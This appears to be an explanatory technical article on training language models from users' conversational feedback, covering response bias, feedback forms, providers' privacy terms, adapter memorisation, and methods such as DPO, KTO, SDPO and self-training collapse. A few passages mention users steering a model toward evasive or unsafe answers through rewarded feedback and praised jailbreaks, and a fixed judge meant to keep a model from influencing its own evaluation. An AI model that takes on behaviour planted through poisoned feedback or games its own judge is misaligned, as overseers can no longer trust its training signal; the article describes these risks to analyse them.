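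Unchanged text is weaker evidence than changed text. If a user sends a draft unchanged, it may be perfect, or she may have been in a hurry. If she copies the draft into her email program and corrects it there, the assistant has only the untouched version and might count it as a success. Such false accepts would be most common among users who regularly edit elsewhere.

### Who answers

The crowdworkers in both chatbot experiments were paid, so neither experiment measures how often ordinary users would reply. Xu and colleagues warn that requests for detailed feedback might discourage real users from talking to the system at all.

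Figures from other kinds of software are not encouraging. Ebrahimi Pourasad, Saghiri and Maalej (2026), in *FeedAIde*, worked with a gym's staff app that had a simple feedback form. Its approximately 20 active users had submitted two reports in more than a year. The paper also cites earlier research on app stores, which found that many reviewers never reply when a developer asks for details, and that those who do often take hours or days.

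A low response rate matters more because people don't answer at random. Suppose a user replies to 30% of questions about bad answers and 5% of questions about good ones. If 100 of 1,000 questions concern bad answers, the system gets 30 replies about bad answers and 45 about good ones. Bad answers then account for 40% of the replies but only 10% of the questions. In a shared model, users with spare time, strong opinions or a professional interest could be overrepresented in the same way. The system can compare answered and unanswered exchanges on known features such as subject and length, but it can't recover the opinions of people who never reply.

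Better questions might persuade more people to answer. For *Feedback by Design*, researchers interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and grouped their difficulties into four "feedback barriers": common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They then built a chatbot with six feedback aids. Twenty people used both this chatbot and ordinary ChatGPT for tasks with a definite goal, and they gave better and more frequent feedback with the aids.

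Ebrahimi Pourasad and colleagues had a language model do some of the writing. It uses a screenshot and the user's recent actions to suggest up to three things the user may want to report, then asks two short follow-up questions. Users of the gym app found this easier and more helpful than the plain form, and two industry experts who assessed 54 reports judged those written with the model's help more complete. These reports were meant for software developers, not for training a model. Suggestions might also steer the user. If the assistant offers "Too formal?" as its first guess, the tenant may tap it and forget to mention the date.

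### What current feedback tools get wrong

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features to see how they ask for feedback. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. Then 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each assessed three feedback tools against 11 criteria. Finally, the researchers built a prototype and watched 13 eBay users try to report problems with it in one-hour interviews.

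Many of the faults they found could directly damage training data:

- Some products hid the feedback buttons until the user hovered over an answer or pressed on it for a while, which favours users who already know where to look.
- Most asked for details about bad answers much more often than about good ones.
- Some offered categories that few users would understand, such as "overactive refusal", and the employees found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate".
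- Users disagreed about whether a thumbs-down referred to the latest output or to the whole feature. A system that applies every vote to the latest answer would mark some good answers as bad.
- Users with a serious complaint sometimes ignored the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it, so votes may underrepresent the worst failures.

Frik and colleagues recommend visible thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with a short label directly below the answer. A vote should count even if the user adds nothing else. The form should then offer six to eight categories, including "Other", allow several choices, and provide a reasonably large comment box. It should explain how feedback benefits the user, since "improving the model" mainly sounds like a benefit to the company. After submitting, users should see a confirmation and have five to ten seconds to withdraw their feedback.

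These recommendations are based on what people did and said in a test, and the researchers didn't measure whether the design raises response rates or produces a better model. eBay funded two of the four researchers and employs the other two, and all the participants were its staff or customers. The form collects votes, categories and comments but doesn't ask what the answer should have been, so a system would still have to produce the corrected answer itself.

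### What users agree to

The tenant's correction arrives with the rest of the conversation, which may include her address, her landlord's name and the days when nobody is home. The three major assistants have different rules for using such conversations in training. These were the terms for personal accounts in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*:

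| Assistant | When the company may train on chats | What happens when a user sends feedback |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unless the user opts out | The company may train on the entire conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Claude | If the user allows it, or for safety models if the chat is flagged for a safety review | The company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
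| Gemini | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on | With the setting off, the company still collects the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files |

A rating is the easiest feedback to give, but it can share the most text. If the tenant has opted out of training and gives the note a thumbs-down because of the date, she may think she has sent only a vote when she has made the whole conversation available. In Frik and colleagues' tests, many users expected the form to include the answer and the messages that led to it, but only two of the 13 mentioned that it might include other data, such as their location or purchase history. In some of the products they inspected, the privacy notice appeared only after the user had submitted the vote.

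A company can also pay someone else to correct the answer. Google tells users that human reviewers assess some Gemini chats and suggest better responses, which it uses to improve its models. The tenant then doesn't have to answer questions, but a stranger reads her conversation. The reviewer also knows less than she does. For example, a contractor in another country couldn't tell from "03/04" alone whether she meant March 4 or April 3.

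In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and to rate and criticise the answers. One aim stated in the documents was to make the model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

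Removing a username doesn't make a conversation anonymous. In *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, Constantin (2026) writes that reviewers may see a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. OpenAI warns that its filter can miss uncommon identifiers. When Cox asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer, but it pointed to a help page after the report appeared.

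European law puts the duty to inform on the company that collects the data. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that this duty applies before any transfer, whether or not the recipient can identify the person. On that reading, OpenAI must inform users even if the contractors don't know who wrote a message. Informing the tenant doesn't inform her landlord, whose name and address are in the note and who hasn't agreed to anything.

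### What stays private on a phone

Qin and colleagues keep selection, questions and training on the device, so contractors don't see the chats and the company doesn't hold a copy. This doesn't protect the buffer from someone who can unlock the phone. The protection also ends if an automatic backup copies the buffer to a server or if the phone sends exchanges to a larger model for grading.

The adapter needs protection too, because a model can reproduce a passage word for word if training has made each successive token likely enough. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* tells users that models "do not store text like a database", which accurately describes the mechanism but doesn't rule out such reproduction. A small buffer makes it more likely through repetition. With Qin and colleagues' settings, the model trains on each stored exchange or a variant of it 400 times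 per round.

The adapter is also large enough to hold the details of the exchanges, not just general habits learned from them. Without their embeddings, 128 exchanges occupy about 0.8 megabytes, while an adapter like Kim and Kim's takes up about 6.2 megabytes at 16-bit precision.

An attacker could work out the landlord's street without making the model recite it. Suppose the attacker copies the adapter and suspects that the landlord lives on one of 200 streets. For each street, the attacker compares the probability of a sentence containing its name with and without the adapter. If training raised the probability of each of the four tokens in the right name from 0.01 to 0.4, the whole name would become 40⁴, or about 2.6 million, times as likely, while the probabilities of the other names may have changed very little.

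Qin and colleagues didn't test their adapters for such leaks, so the size of the risk in their setup is unknown. It is safest to assume that an adapter is as sensitive as the conversations it was trained on. The phone can encrypt both and replace names and addresses with placeholders before training, although automatic replacement will miss some. Differentially private training caps each example's influence on an update and adds random noise, which provably limits what an adapter reveals about any one example. With only 128 examples, however, enough noise to hide one of them would probably also obscure much of what the adapter could learn from the others.

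### Deleting an exchange after training

Deleting a conversation usually prevents its future use but doesn't undo past use. Anthropic promises in *Updates to our consumer terms* not to use deleted conversations in future training. Its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that when users withdraw permission, their data remains in models already trained and in training already started. Once human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deletes it.

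A phone can do better because the adapter's weights are the only ones that can contain traces of the exchange. The system has to delete the stored text, its embedding, and any synthetic variants and backups. It can then discard the adapter, which removes the remaining traces but also everything else the adapter had learned. Training a new adapter on the remaining exchanges would take about three days of computing on a phone with Qin and colleagues' settings.

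Even that may not restore everything. If each round of training continues from the previous adapter, the current one also reflects older exchanges whose text the phone no longer stores. The phone could go back to an adapter saved before the deleted exchange was first used in training, but it would lose anything learned since then from exchanges that are no longer stored.

Some information is therefore better kept out of the weights. The phone can store the landlord's address as ordinary text and insert it into the prompt when the tenant asks for a letter, as SPRInG does with its stored items. If the tenant moves or changes her mind, she can delete that text immediately. The adapter can learn habits that would do less harm if they leaked, such as writing the day before the month.

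## Updating the model from the selected exchanges

Suppose the tenant has approved the corrected note, and the buffer holds both versions. They differ only in the date, which is "on March 4" in the original and "on 3 April" in the correction. Each training method turns this exchange into a loss, a number that training reduces by adjusting the model's weights. The methods differ in what they require from the user and in which parts of the note they change.

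### Imitating the corrected note

Supervised fine-tuning needs only the request and the corrected note. Its loss is

L = −Σ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ ... yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the request, yᵢ is the i-th token of the corrected note, and π is the probability the model gives that token after the request and the preceding tokens. Suppose that after "on" the model gives "March" a probability of 0.70 and "3" only 0.05. The token "3" then adds −log 0.05, or 3.00, to the loss, while a token in the greeting with a probability of 0.95 adds 0.05. The upward push on each token is proportional to 1 minus its probability, so "3" gets 19 times as strong a push as the greeting. Most of the update goes to the date, although the loss contains no information about the tenant's complaint.

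This works because only the date changed. In a complete rewrite, many other tokens would also have had low probabilities, and training would have raised those about as strongly as the date's. The loss doesn't include the original note, so "March" becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1.

### Comparing the two notes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed it as a simpler form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older procedure first trains a reward model on people's preferences. It then trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from a frozen copy of itself, the reference model. The best possible result of that second step has a known formula:

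π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model's probability, β sets the cost of moving away from the reference model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both notes, so it drops out when we subtract one reward from the other. The language model's own probabilities can therefore take the place of a separate reward model, and the loss for one pair is

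L = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

where y_w is the corrected note, y_l is the original, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. On a phone, the reference model needs no extra storage, since switching off the adapter restores it.

At the start of training, the two models assign the same probability to each note, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the corrected note and halves that of the original, the loss with β = 0.1 falls to 0.63. The words before the date are the same in both notes, so their contributions cancel.

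The loss depends only on how much the corrected note's likelihood has changed relative to the original's. If the corrected note became half as likely and the original an eighth as likely, the loss would also be 0.63, even though the model would be less likely to write the right answer. Adding the supervised loss on the corrected note counteracts this drop.

Too much training on one pair is also risky. With β = 0.1, the preference probability in the loss reaches 90% only after the odds between the two notes have shifted by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If the notes differ in only two tokens, nearly all of that shift has to come from those two. Qin and colleagues' 100 passes over their buffer could therefore make the model apply a single correction very rigidly. Fewer passes or a larger β would limit this.

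### When there is only a thumbs-down

If the tenant had only tapped the thumbs-down button, the system would have no corrected note and no pair. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, describe a method that needs only a yes or no for each answer. Its full name is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. *SLIME* (2026) gives the loss for one answer as

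λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) if the answer is desirable

λ_U × σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is undesirable

Here r is log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], and z₀ is the reference point, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model over all its answers. λ_D is the weight on good examples, and λ_U is the weight on bad ones.

Training on a thumbs-down for the tenant's note makes the whole note less likely, including the greeting. If she approves other notes with the same greeting, training on those makes the greeting more likely again. Training can single out the date as the likely fault only after many ratings, and none of those ratings includes the correct date, 3 April.

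Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters, even though they had split each pair into two separate examples for KTO. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. This matters because users rarely praise answers; in WildChat, complaints outnumber praise by about 17 to 1. Giving both equal influence would require a λ_D about 17 times as large as λ_U, but each praised jailbreak would then also count about 17 times as much as a complaint.

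The two losses also respond differently to wrong labels. Suppose the tenant marks an answer as bad by tapping the wrong button, and after some training β(r − z₀) for that answer is 5, which strongly contradicts her rating. The KTO update is proportional to σ(5) × (1 − σ(5)), or 0.007, compared with a maximum of 0.25, so the example has almost no effect. If the model ranks a pair contrary to its label by the same margin, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.993 out of 1. KTO is therefore less likely to fit a mistaken rating, but it may also fail to learn from a correct rating that is hard to fit.

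### Rescoring an answer after the user's reply

Kleine Buening and colleagues train on the user's reply directly, without a rating, a corrected answer or a separate reward model. Their method is called SDPO, for Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, and despite the name it isn't a version of DPO. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a request x with y, and the user replies with o.
2. The program adds o to the request, labels it as a future message from the user, and tells the model to use it as guidance.
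3. The model goes through its old answer again and calculates how likely each token would have been with this extra information. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. The program compares the new probability of each token with the old one:

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ ... yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁ ... yᵢ₋₁)]

5. Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely, in proportion to its size.

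In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented:

| Token | Before the complaint | After the complaint | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.22 |
| comma | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

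Most of the penalty falls on the comma because the answer should have ended there. Given the comma, the rest of the sentence is almost as likely as before.

Penalising the comma makes the right answer more likely, even though nobody has shown the model that answer. Suppose the marker that ends an answer had a probability of 0.50 at that point. The model calculates its probabilities from a raw score for every possible token. Before multiplication by the learning rate, the update changes the comma's score by −2.30 × (1 − 0.30) = −1.61 and the end marker's by +2.30 × 0.50 = +1.15, so the model is more likely to stop after "YES" next time.

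The loss behind this procedure compares all possible tokens at each position:

L = Σ KL(π(· | x, y₁ ... yᵢ₋₁) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y₁ ... yᵢ₋₁))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The bar means that training treats the rescored distribution as a fixed target. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the simpler update based only on the tokens in the answer, and they prove that it gives the same result on average. Their proof assumes that the model being trained wrote the answer. In their main experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers, so the proof applies there only if the program draws a fresh token from the trained model at each position, which they don't mention.

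With the tenant's note, the method should penalise "March". It would probably also penalise the stiffer phrases, because her reply asks for a friendlier note and the formula does not distinguish a lasting correction from a request about this one letter. Her radiator question should have less effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues plotted A for 24 illustrative exchanges and found values close to zero when the user's reply was unrelated, such as a multiplication problem after a request for an email. When the user asked for a more formal email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had strongly negative values.

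They also argue that SDPO maximises the user's satisfaction under idealised assumptions. One assumption is that the model treats the user's reply as Bayesian evidence, which makes answers likely to provoke that reply more probable. People write "I said YES or NO only" mainly after long answers, so a Bayesian update on that complaint would make long answers more probable. SDPO relies on the complaint making them less probable, which happens because the model is instructed to use the reply as guidance. The experiments are therefore better evidence for SDPO than the theory is.

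### What hindsight training achieved

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on the same 14,000 feedback-rich conversations from WildFeedback. The table shows scores before and after training:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
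| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, supervised | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the hard prompts are mostly mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. Most changes are small. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so a difference of one or two points may well be chance. Qwen3-4B's gain of 8.2 points is much more convincing, but the model got slightly worse at the hard prompts. Still, it's encouraging that such messy data did so little damage.

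The choice of conversations mattered for Qwen3-8B. With 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, its AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7, and its score on the hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Irrelevant replies have little effect on rescoring, but a system that can store only a few exchanges would still do better to choose those with informative replies.

As a check, the researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, and its score on the hard prompts fell from 9.0 to 3.1. Older models had written many of those answers, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The result shows that imitating unchecked answers can harm a model, but it is weak evidence about supervised fine-tuning on corrected ones.

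A second set of experiments is closer to the tenant's situation. Qwen3-4B summarised posts for a simulated user who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. The trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in more than 95% after 200. With batches of 16, 50 interactions are about three updates. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn over 1,500 interactions and kept the earlier ones.

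Real users would probably teach a model more slowly than the simulated user, who commented on the style of every answer. At WildChat's rate, the tenant makes about five complaints a day, so 50 would take her ten days. In the summarising test, Qwen3-8B played both the user and the judge. The judge was told to ignore factual errors, so the test did not measure whether the summaries remained accurate.

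Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO can't tell benign signals from adversarial ones. A user who keeps rewarding evasive or unsafe answers could push the model toward giving more of them. They suggest that adding principles to the rescoring prompt might help the model interpret such feedback, but they didn't test this.

### Rewriting the answer or learning a reward

SDPO never produces an improved answer that somebody could check. Jin and colleagues do have the model rewrite its answer, and they train on the resulting pair with DPO. Their loss is the one above, with the user's persona added to the request. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, so minimising it literally would train the model towards the rejected answers. The results suggest that this is only a misprint.)

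Many requests get no useful reply. For these, Jin and colleagues have the model write 64 answers, which an existing reward model scores with the persona in view. The best and worst answers form the pair. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 model preferred the answers of a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama to ChatGPT's original ones, on held-out conversations of 100 WildChat users:

| Training | Personalisation | Following instructions | Overall |
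|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| New answers written without the user's feedback | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by feedback | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Reward model without personas | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Reward model with personas | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Feedback-guided rewrites raised the overall score by 19.5 points, and rewrites without feedback raised it by 13.8, so the user's comments account for about six points. On AlpacaEval, the comments made almost no difference (35.2% with feedback and 34.7% without). Training with the reward model reached 77.9% with personas and 77.0% without. Most of that improvement must have come from the reward model, which had learned from other people's preferences.

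Ten human participants also preferred both trained models to the original Llama. They chose the model trained on guided rewrites in 72.6% of comparisons and the one trained with persona-based rewards in 74.0%.

The guided method gained 23.4 points in the user-based evaluation and 17.7 on standard tests when a reward model filtered out poor requests and rewrites, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without the filter. Part of the noise in the data may come from how Jin and colleagues prepared it. They replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's but kept the users' messages, so a complaint may concern a fault that the new answer doesn't have.

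DPO also beat supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers in both versions of the method. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the rejected answers, which give the model examples of what to avoid. They found that data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount from 10. That favours a service shared by many users, although a model on a phone doesn't need the variety if it only has to learn one person's habits.

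A complaint can be useful even when it doesn't contain the solution. In a mathematics experiment, simulated users pointed only to the step that contained an error. Training on the resulting rewrites raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users took the location of each error from human annotations, so they were more reliable than most real users would be.

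Peng and colleagues take a less direct route and use the feedback to train a reward model, WildReward, which can then score answers to requests that nobody has commented on. It sorts feedback into four levels: 1 for rejection, 2 for correction of an error, 3 for engaged follow-up and 4 for explicit satisfaction. For an answer with level y, the loss is

L = −Σ [1(y > k) log P(y > k) + (1 − 1(y > k)) log(1 − P(y > k))], for k = 1, 2, 3

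where 1(y > k) is 1 if the level is above k and 0 otherwise, and P(y > k) is the model's estimate of that probability. The answer's score is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities.

The tenant's reply corrects an error, so her note has level 2. Suppose the reward model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 that the level is above 1, 2 and 3. The score is then 2.6 and the loss is 1.13. Most of the loss comes from the second probability, which training will lower. The method uses the order of the levels without assuming they are equally spaced. But it reduces "No, it's 3 April" to a 2, and the reward model has to learn from many examples what makes an answer a 2.

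WildReward's confidence closely matched its accuracy, differing by less than three percentage points on average in a test with pairs of answers. When it scored the two answers at least 0.2 apart, which happened for about half the pairs, it chose the right one 87% of the time. A system could train on those pairs and send the rest to a person or a stronger model.

Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama in two ways. In the offline version, the model wrote four answers to each request before training began, and DPO used the best and worst. The average score over six tests rose only from 58.1% to 58.6%. In the online version, the current model wrote eight new answers at each step, and the average rose to 62.6%. The larger number of answers may explain part of the difference, but Peng and colleagues attribute it mainly to the offline answers being fixed,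 so that they represent the model less well as it changes. A small buffer could have the same problem, since it may hold notes that the tenant's assistant wrote weeks and several updates ago.

### Turning complaints into rules

A system doesn't have to train on every correction it extracts. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes UNO, a system that first turns each complaint into short rules, such as "use accessible, non-technical news style". The model revises its answer to follow them, which produces a preference pair. UNO then groups similar requests and rules and decides what to do with each group.

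To make that decision, UNO has the model predict the rules for each request without seeing the user's feedback. If the predictions are close to the real rules, UNO trains an adapter on the group with DPO plus the supervised loss. It keeps the adapter only if a model judge, given the rules, prefers the adapter's answers often enough. If the predictions are far off or the adapter fails this test, UNO trains a critic instead. The critic comments on the model's first draft, and the unchanged model then revises the draft.

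The reasoning is that random noise rarely matches the model's predictions. Suppose a fifth of the feedback is noise, and good feedback is ten times as likely as noise to match the predictions. Then only 2.4% of the matching feedback is noise. For feedback far from the predictions, Wang and colleagues assume that noise still makes up about a fifth, because the model can't distinguish useful new information from a mistake. The tenant's date format could easily fall into this second category, because a correction specific to one person is hard to tell from an error without earlier data about her.

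On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated users, direct training on UNO's own pairs had mixed results. For short requests that needed long answers, Qwen3-8B scored 74.4 before training, 70.0 after supervised fine-tuning, 70.4 after DPO and 77.1 with UNO. For short requests with short answers, the corresponding scores were 72.4, 75.0, 72.9 and 76.3. However, the critic slows UNO's answers, which took on average 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as the original model's.

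Retrieving the rules and adding them to the prompt was worse than doing nothing. The two scores fell to between 71.5 and 72.4 for long answers and between 66.5 and 67.7 for short ones. Wang and colleagues think that rules from old requests often don't fit new requests that only look similar. This is a smaller problem for one person's lasting preferences. The rule "Write the day before the month" applies to every letter the tenant sends, so her phone could include it in each prompt.

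### Generating an adapter instead of training one

A network that generates an adapter, as WASP's does, is called a hypernetwork. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues at Google built one for phones (*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, 2026). The phone's own language model, with a small added adapter, condenses examples of a user's writing into a list of numbers. A set of small networks converts that list into the two thin matrices of a new LoRA adapter. The phone can then delete the hypernetwork's extra parts and keep only the new adapter.

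The training that takes the most computation happens beforehand, away from the phone. For each training user, the hypernetwork generates an adapter from some of the user's examples, and the program measures how well the adapter predicts the others. Training adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce the error, so it gradually learns which kinds of adapter suit which kinds of writer. With models of 1 and 2 billion parameters, the generated adapters got the best or nearly the best ROUGE-1 scores on three writing tasks. On the two tasks with longer texts, they scored higher than a single shared adapter for more than three quarters of users in almost every setup.

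Augenstein and colleagues consider ordinary fine-tuning too demanding to be practical on a phone. Geyko and colleagues' iPhone experiment shows that it is possible, though slow. Some people might still need it, because a hypernetwork relies on similarities between its user and the users it learned from. Augenstein and colleagues expect a hypernetwork to serve an unusual user poorly and think that only ordinary fine-tuning would help such a person much.

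WASP, by Xie and colleagues, can also update the adapter as new interactions arrive. It keeps a compact summary of the user, mixes it with a learned starting point, adds information from the new interactions, and converts the result into a new adapter. Storage stays at 8.7 megabytes per user regardless of the history's length. After 20,000 tokens of history, training a new adapter takes over 100 times as much computation as one WASP update.

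WASP can skip updates that seem unnecessary. For each batch of interactions, it calculates how much worse the personalised model predicts the user's text than the unpersonalised one, which is the same comparison as in the first term of Kim and Kim's score. It keeps a running total of these values, resets it to zero whenever it would become negative, and updates the model when the total reaches a threshold. With values of 0.10, −0.20, 0.15 and 0.20 and a threshold of 0.25, the totals are 0.10, 0, 0.15 and 0.35, so WASP updates the model after the fourth batch.

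On product reviews in chronological order, WASP averaged a ROUGE-1 score of 0.336, compared with 0.326 for separately trained adapters and 0.279 without personalisation. On paper abstracts, WASP scored 0.405, the adapters 0.392 and the model without personalisation 0.399. WASP is therefore at least competitive with ordinary training on these tasks, and each update takes a fraction of the computation.

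Neither hypernetwork has learned from corrections in conversation. Both receive requests paired with the user's own texts, so giving them the tenant's uncorrected notes could teach them the assistant's mistakes. WASP did well in a semi-artificial test with explicit changes in people's taste in films, following 100% of the revised preferences and 99.7% of the unchanged ones. But the tenant's remark about the date is a lone preference amid unrelated dialogue, and Xie and colleagues leave such sparse preferences to future research.

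### Matching the method to the feedback

No experiment has compared all these methods on the same real conversations, so the choice depends mostly on what the user has provided:

| Feedback | Suitable method | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A small edit to the model's answer | DPO with the supervised loss added | Few passes over each pair |
| A complete answer in the user's own words | Supervised fine-tuning | Check that the wording is worth imitating too |
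| Only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | KTO | Collect many ratings and check the praised answers |
| A reply that explains the problem | SDPO, or a rewrite followed by DPO | Separate lasting corrections from one-off wishes |
| Mixed feedback from many users | A reward model with online training | Filter the data and correct complaints about justified refusals |
| Plenty of the user's own writing | A generated adapter | Compare it with ordinary training for unusual users |
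| A fact or rule that may change | Text in the prompt | Retrieve it only where it applies |

When a reply explains the problem, the choice between SDPO and a rewrite depends on whether anyone can check the result. A rewrite takes longer, but the tenant can check the date in the new note. SDPO takes less compute because the model only rereads its answer, but it changes token probabilities, which she can't inspect. SDPO also seems to need a model that understands the complaint well, since Kleine Buening and colleagues saw smaller gains or side effects in some of their weaker models.

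The tenant's date format hardly needs training at first. Her assistant can put the rule in the prompt today and save the pairs from her corrections. If she corrects several more dates, it will have enough pairs for a cautious round of DPO, and can then remove the rule from the prompt.

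## What happens when updates repeat for weeks

After one cautious round of DPO, the tenant can ask for a few more notes and check whether the dates are right. If her phone trains every night, mistakes can build on each other. A failure in Monday's training data can make Tuesday's answers worse, which leaves more failures for the acceptance rule to misclassify.

Most experiments stop after a few rounds, too early to detect this. Kongsilp followed small models through 127 simulated runs. Most lasted 14 days, and the longest lasted a year.

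### Shopping by day, training by night

In most runs, the smaller Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Kongsilp used a version with 1,000 products. One request was for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model searches and opens product pages until it buys something or reaches the limit of 15 steps. A reward from 0 to 1 measures how well the purchase matches the request, and a reward below 0.5 counts as a failure.

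Each day follows the same cycle:

1. The model attempts 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt.
2. An acceptance rule picks the attempts to learn from.
3. If the rule rejects an attempt, the model tries again with the user's comment as a hint. A successful retry joins the training data and forms a preference pair with the failed attempt.
4. At night, the system trains the adapter on the accepted attempts with supervised fine-tuning and on the pairs with DPO. It also replays the 150 most recent examples, where each step of an attempt is one example.
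5. The next morning, the model takes an exam of 50 tasks that it never trains on. Its score is the average reward, from 0 to 100.

The first experiment compared four acceptance rules and a model that never trained, with five runs of each. The simulated user stayed silent 20% of the time and otherwise gave one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome.

| Acceptance rule | Evidence it uses | Average score on day 14 |
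|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own reward | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the user gave, never misread | 41.6 |
| Self-judgment | The model's record of its own attempt | 27.0 |
| Self-judgment with the user's words | The same record and the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| No training | None | 14.2 |

With the true outcome as the reward, the score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. This is an upper limit, because no assistant in ordinary use has that reward.

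Self-judgment looked almost as good at first. After seven days, the models that judged themselves averaged 55, or 45 if they also saw the user's words. By day 14, all nine completed runs had fallen below their day-7 scores, so stopping after a week would have made the method look successful.

Kongsilp then ran self-judgment with the user's words for a full year, again in five runs. The average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. Three of the five runs ended at 0. A single year-long run that used the true outcome instead stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week on. Kongsilp also tried a falling learning rate and two designs that froze older adapters and added new ones, but all three lost much of their gains by day 14.

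*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports a similar decline in models that write programs. After five rounds of training on their own output, all four families of models scored lower on two programming tests than they had at the start. Having the model or an outside check review the code before training changed how far the scores fell but didn't reliably prevent the drop.

The shopping scores measure a narrow skill, which is finishing a purchase. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of exam tasks, and those purchases earned an average reward of 67 out of 100. After two weeks of training with the true outcome, it bought something in 99% of tasks, with an average reward of 63 per purchase. The score therefore rose from 13 to 62 entirely because the model finished more purchases, and its choice of products didn't improve. In runs that "collapsed", the model had almost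 stopped buying.

This also explains how the stated verdict could work with so little data. In two weeks it accepted at most seven attempts per run, none of them failures, yet three of its five runs reached between 54 and 61. A few correct examples can teach a model to press "Buy Now", but they would probably teach it much less about writing to a landlord.

### Polite reactions to failure

Using the stated verdict means assuming that nobody misreads a user. For a more realistic rule, Kongsilp built a separate small model that takes as input the request, the user's next message and the type of move the user made, such as leaving or repeating the request. It isn't given the shopping model's attempt, and its weights stay fixed, so the shopping model can't change how it is judged. The small model outputs 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (one part wrong), 0 (wrong) or "unclear", in which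 case the shopping model learns nothing from the reaction.

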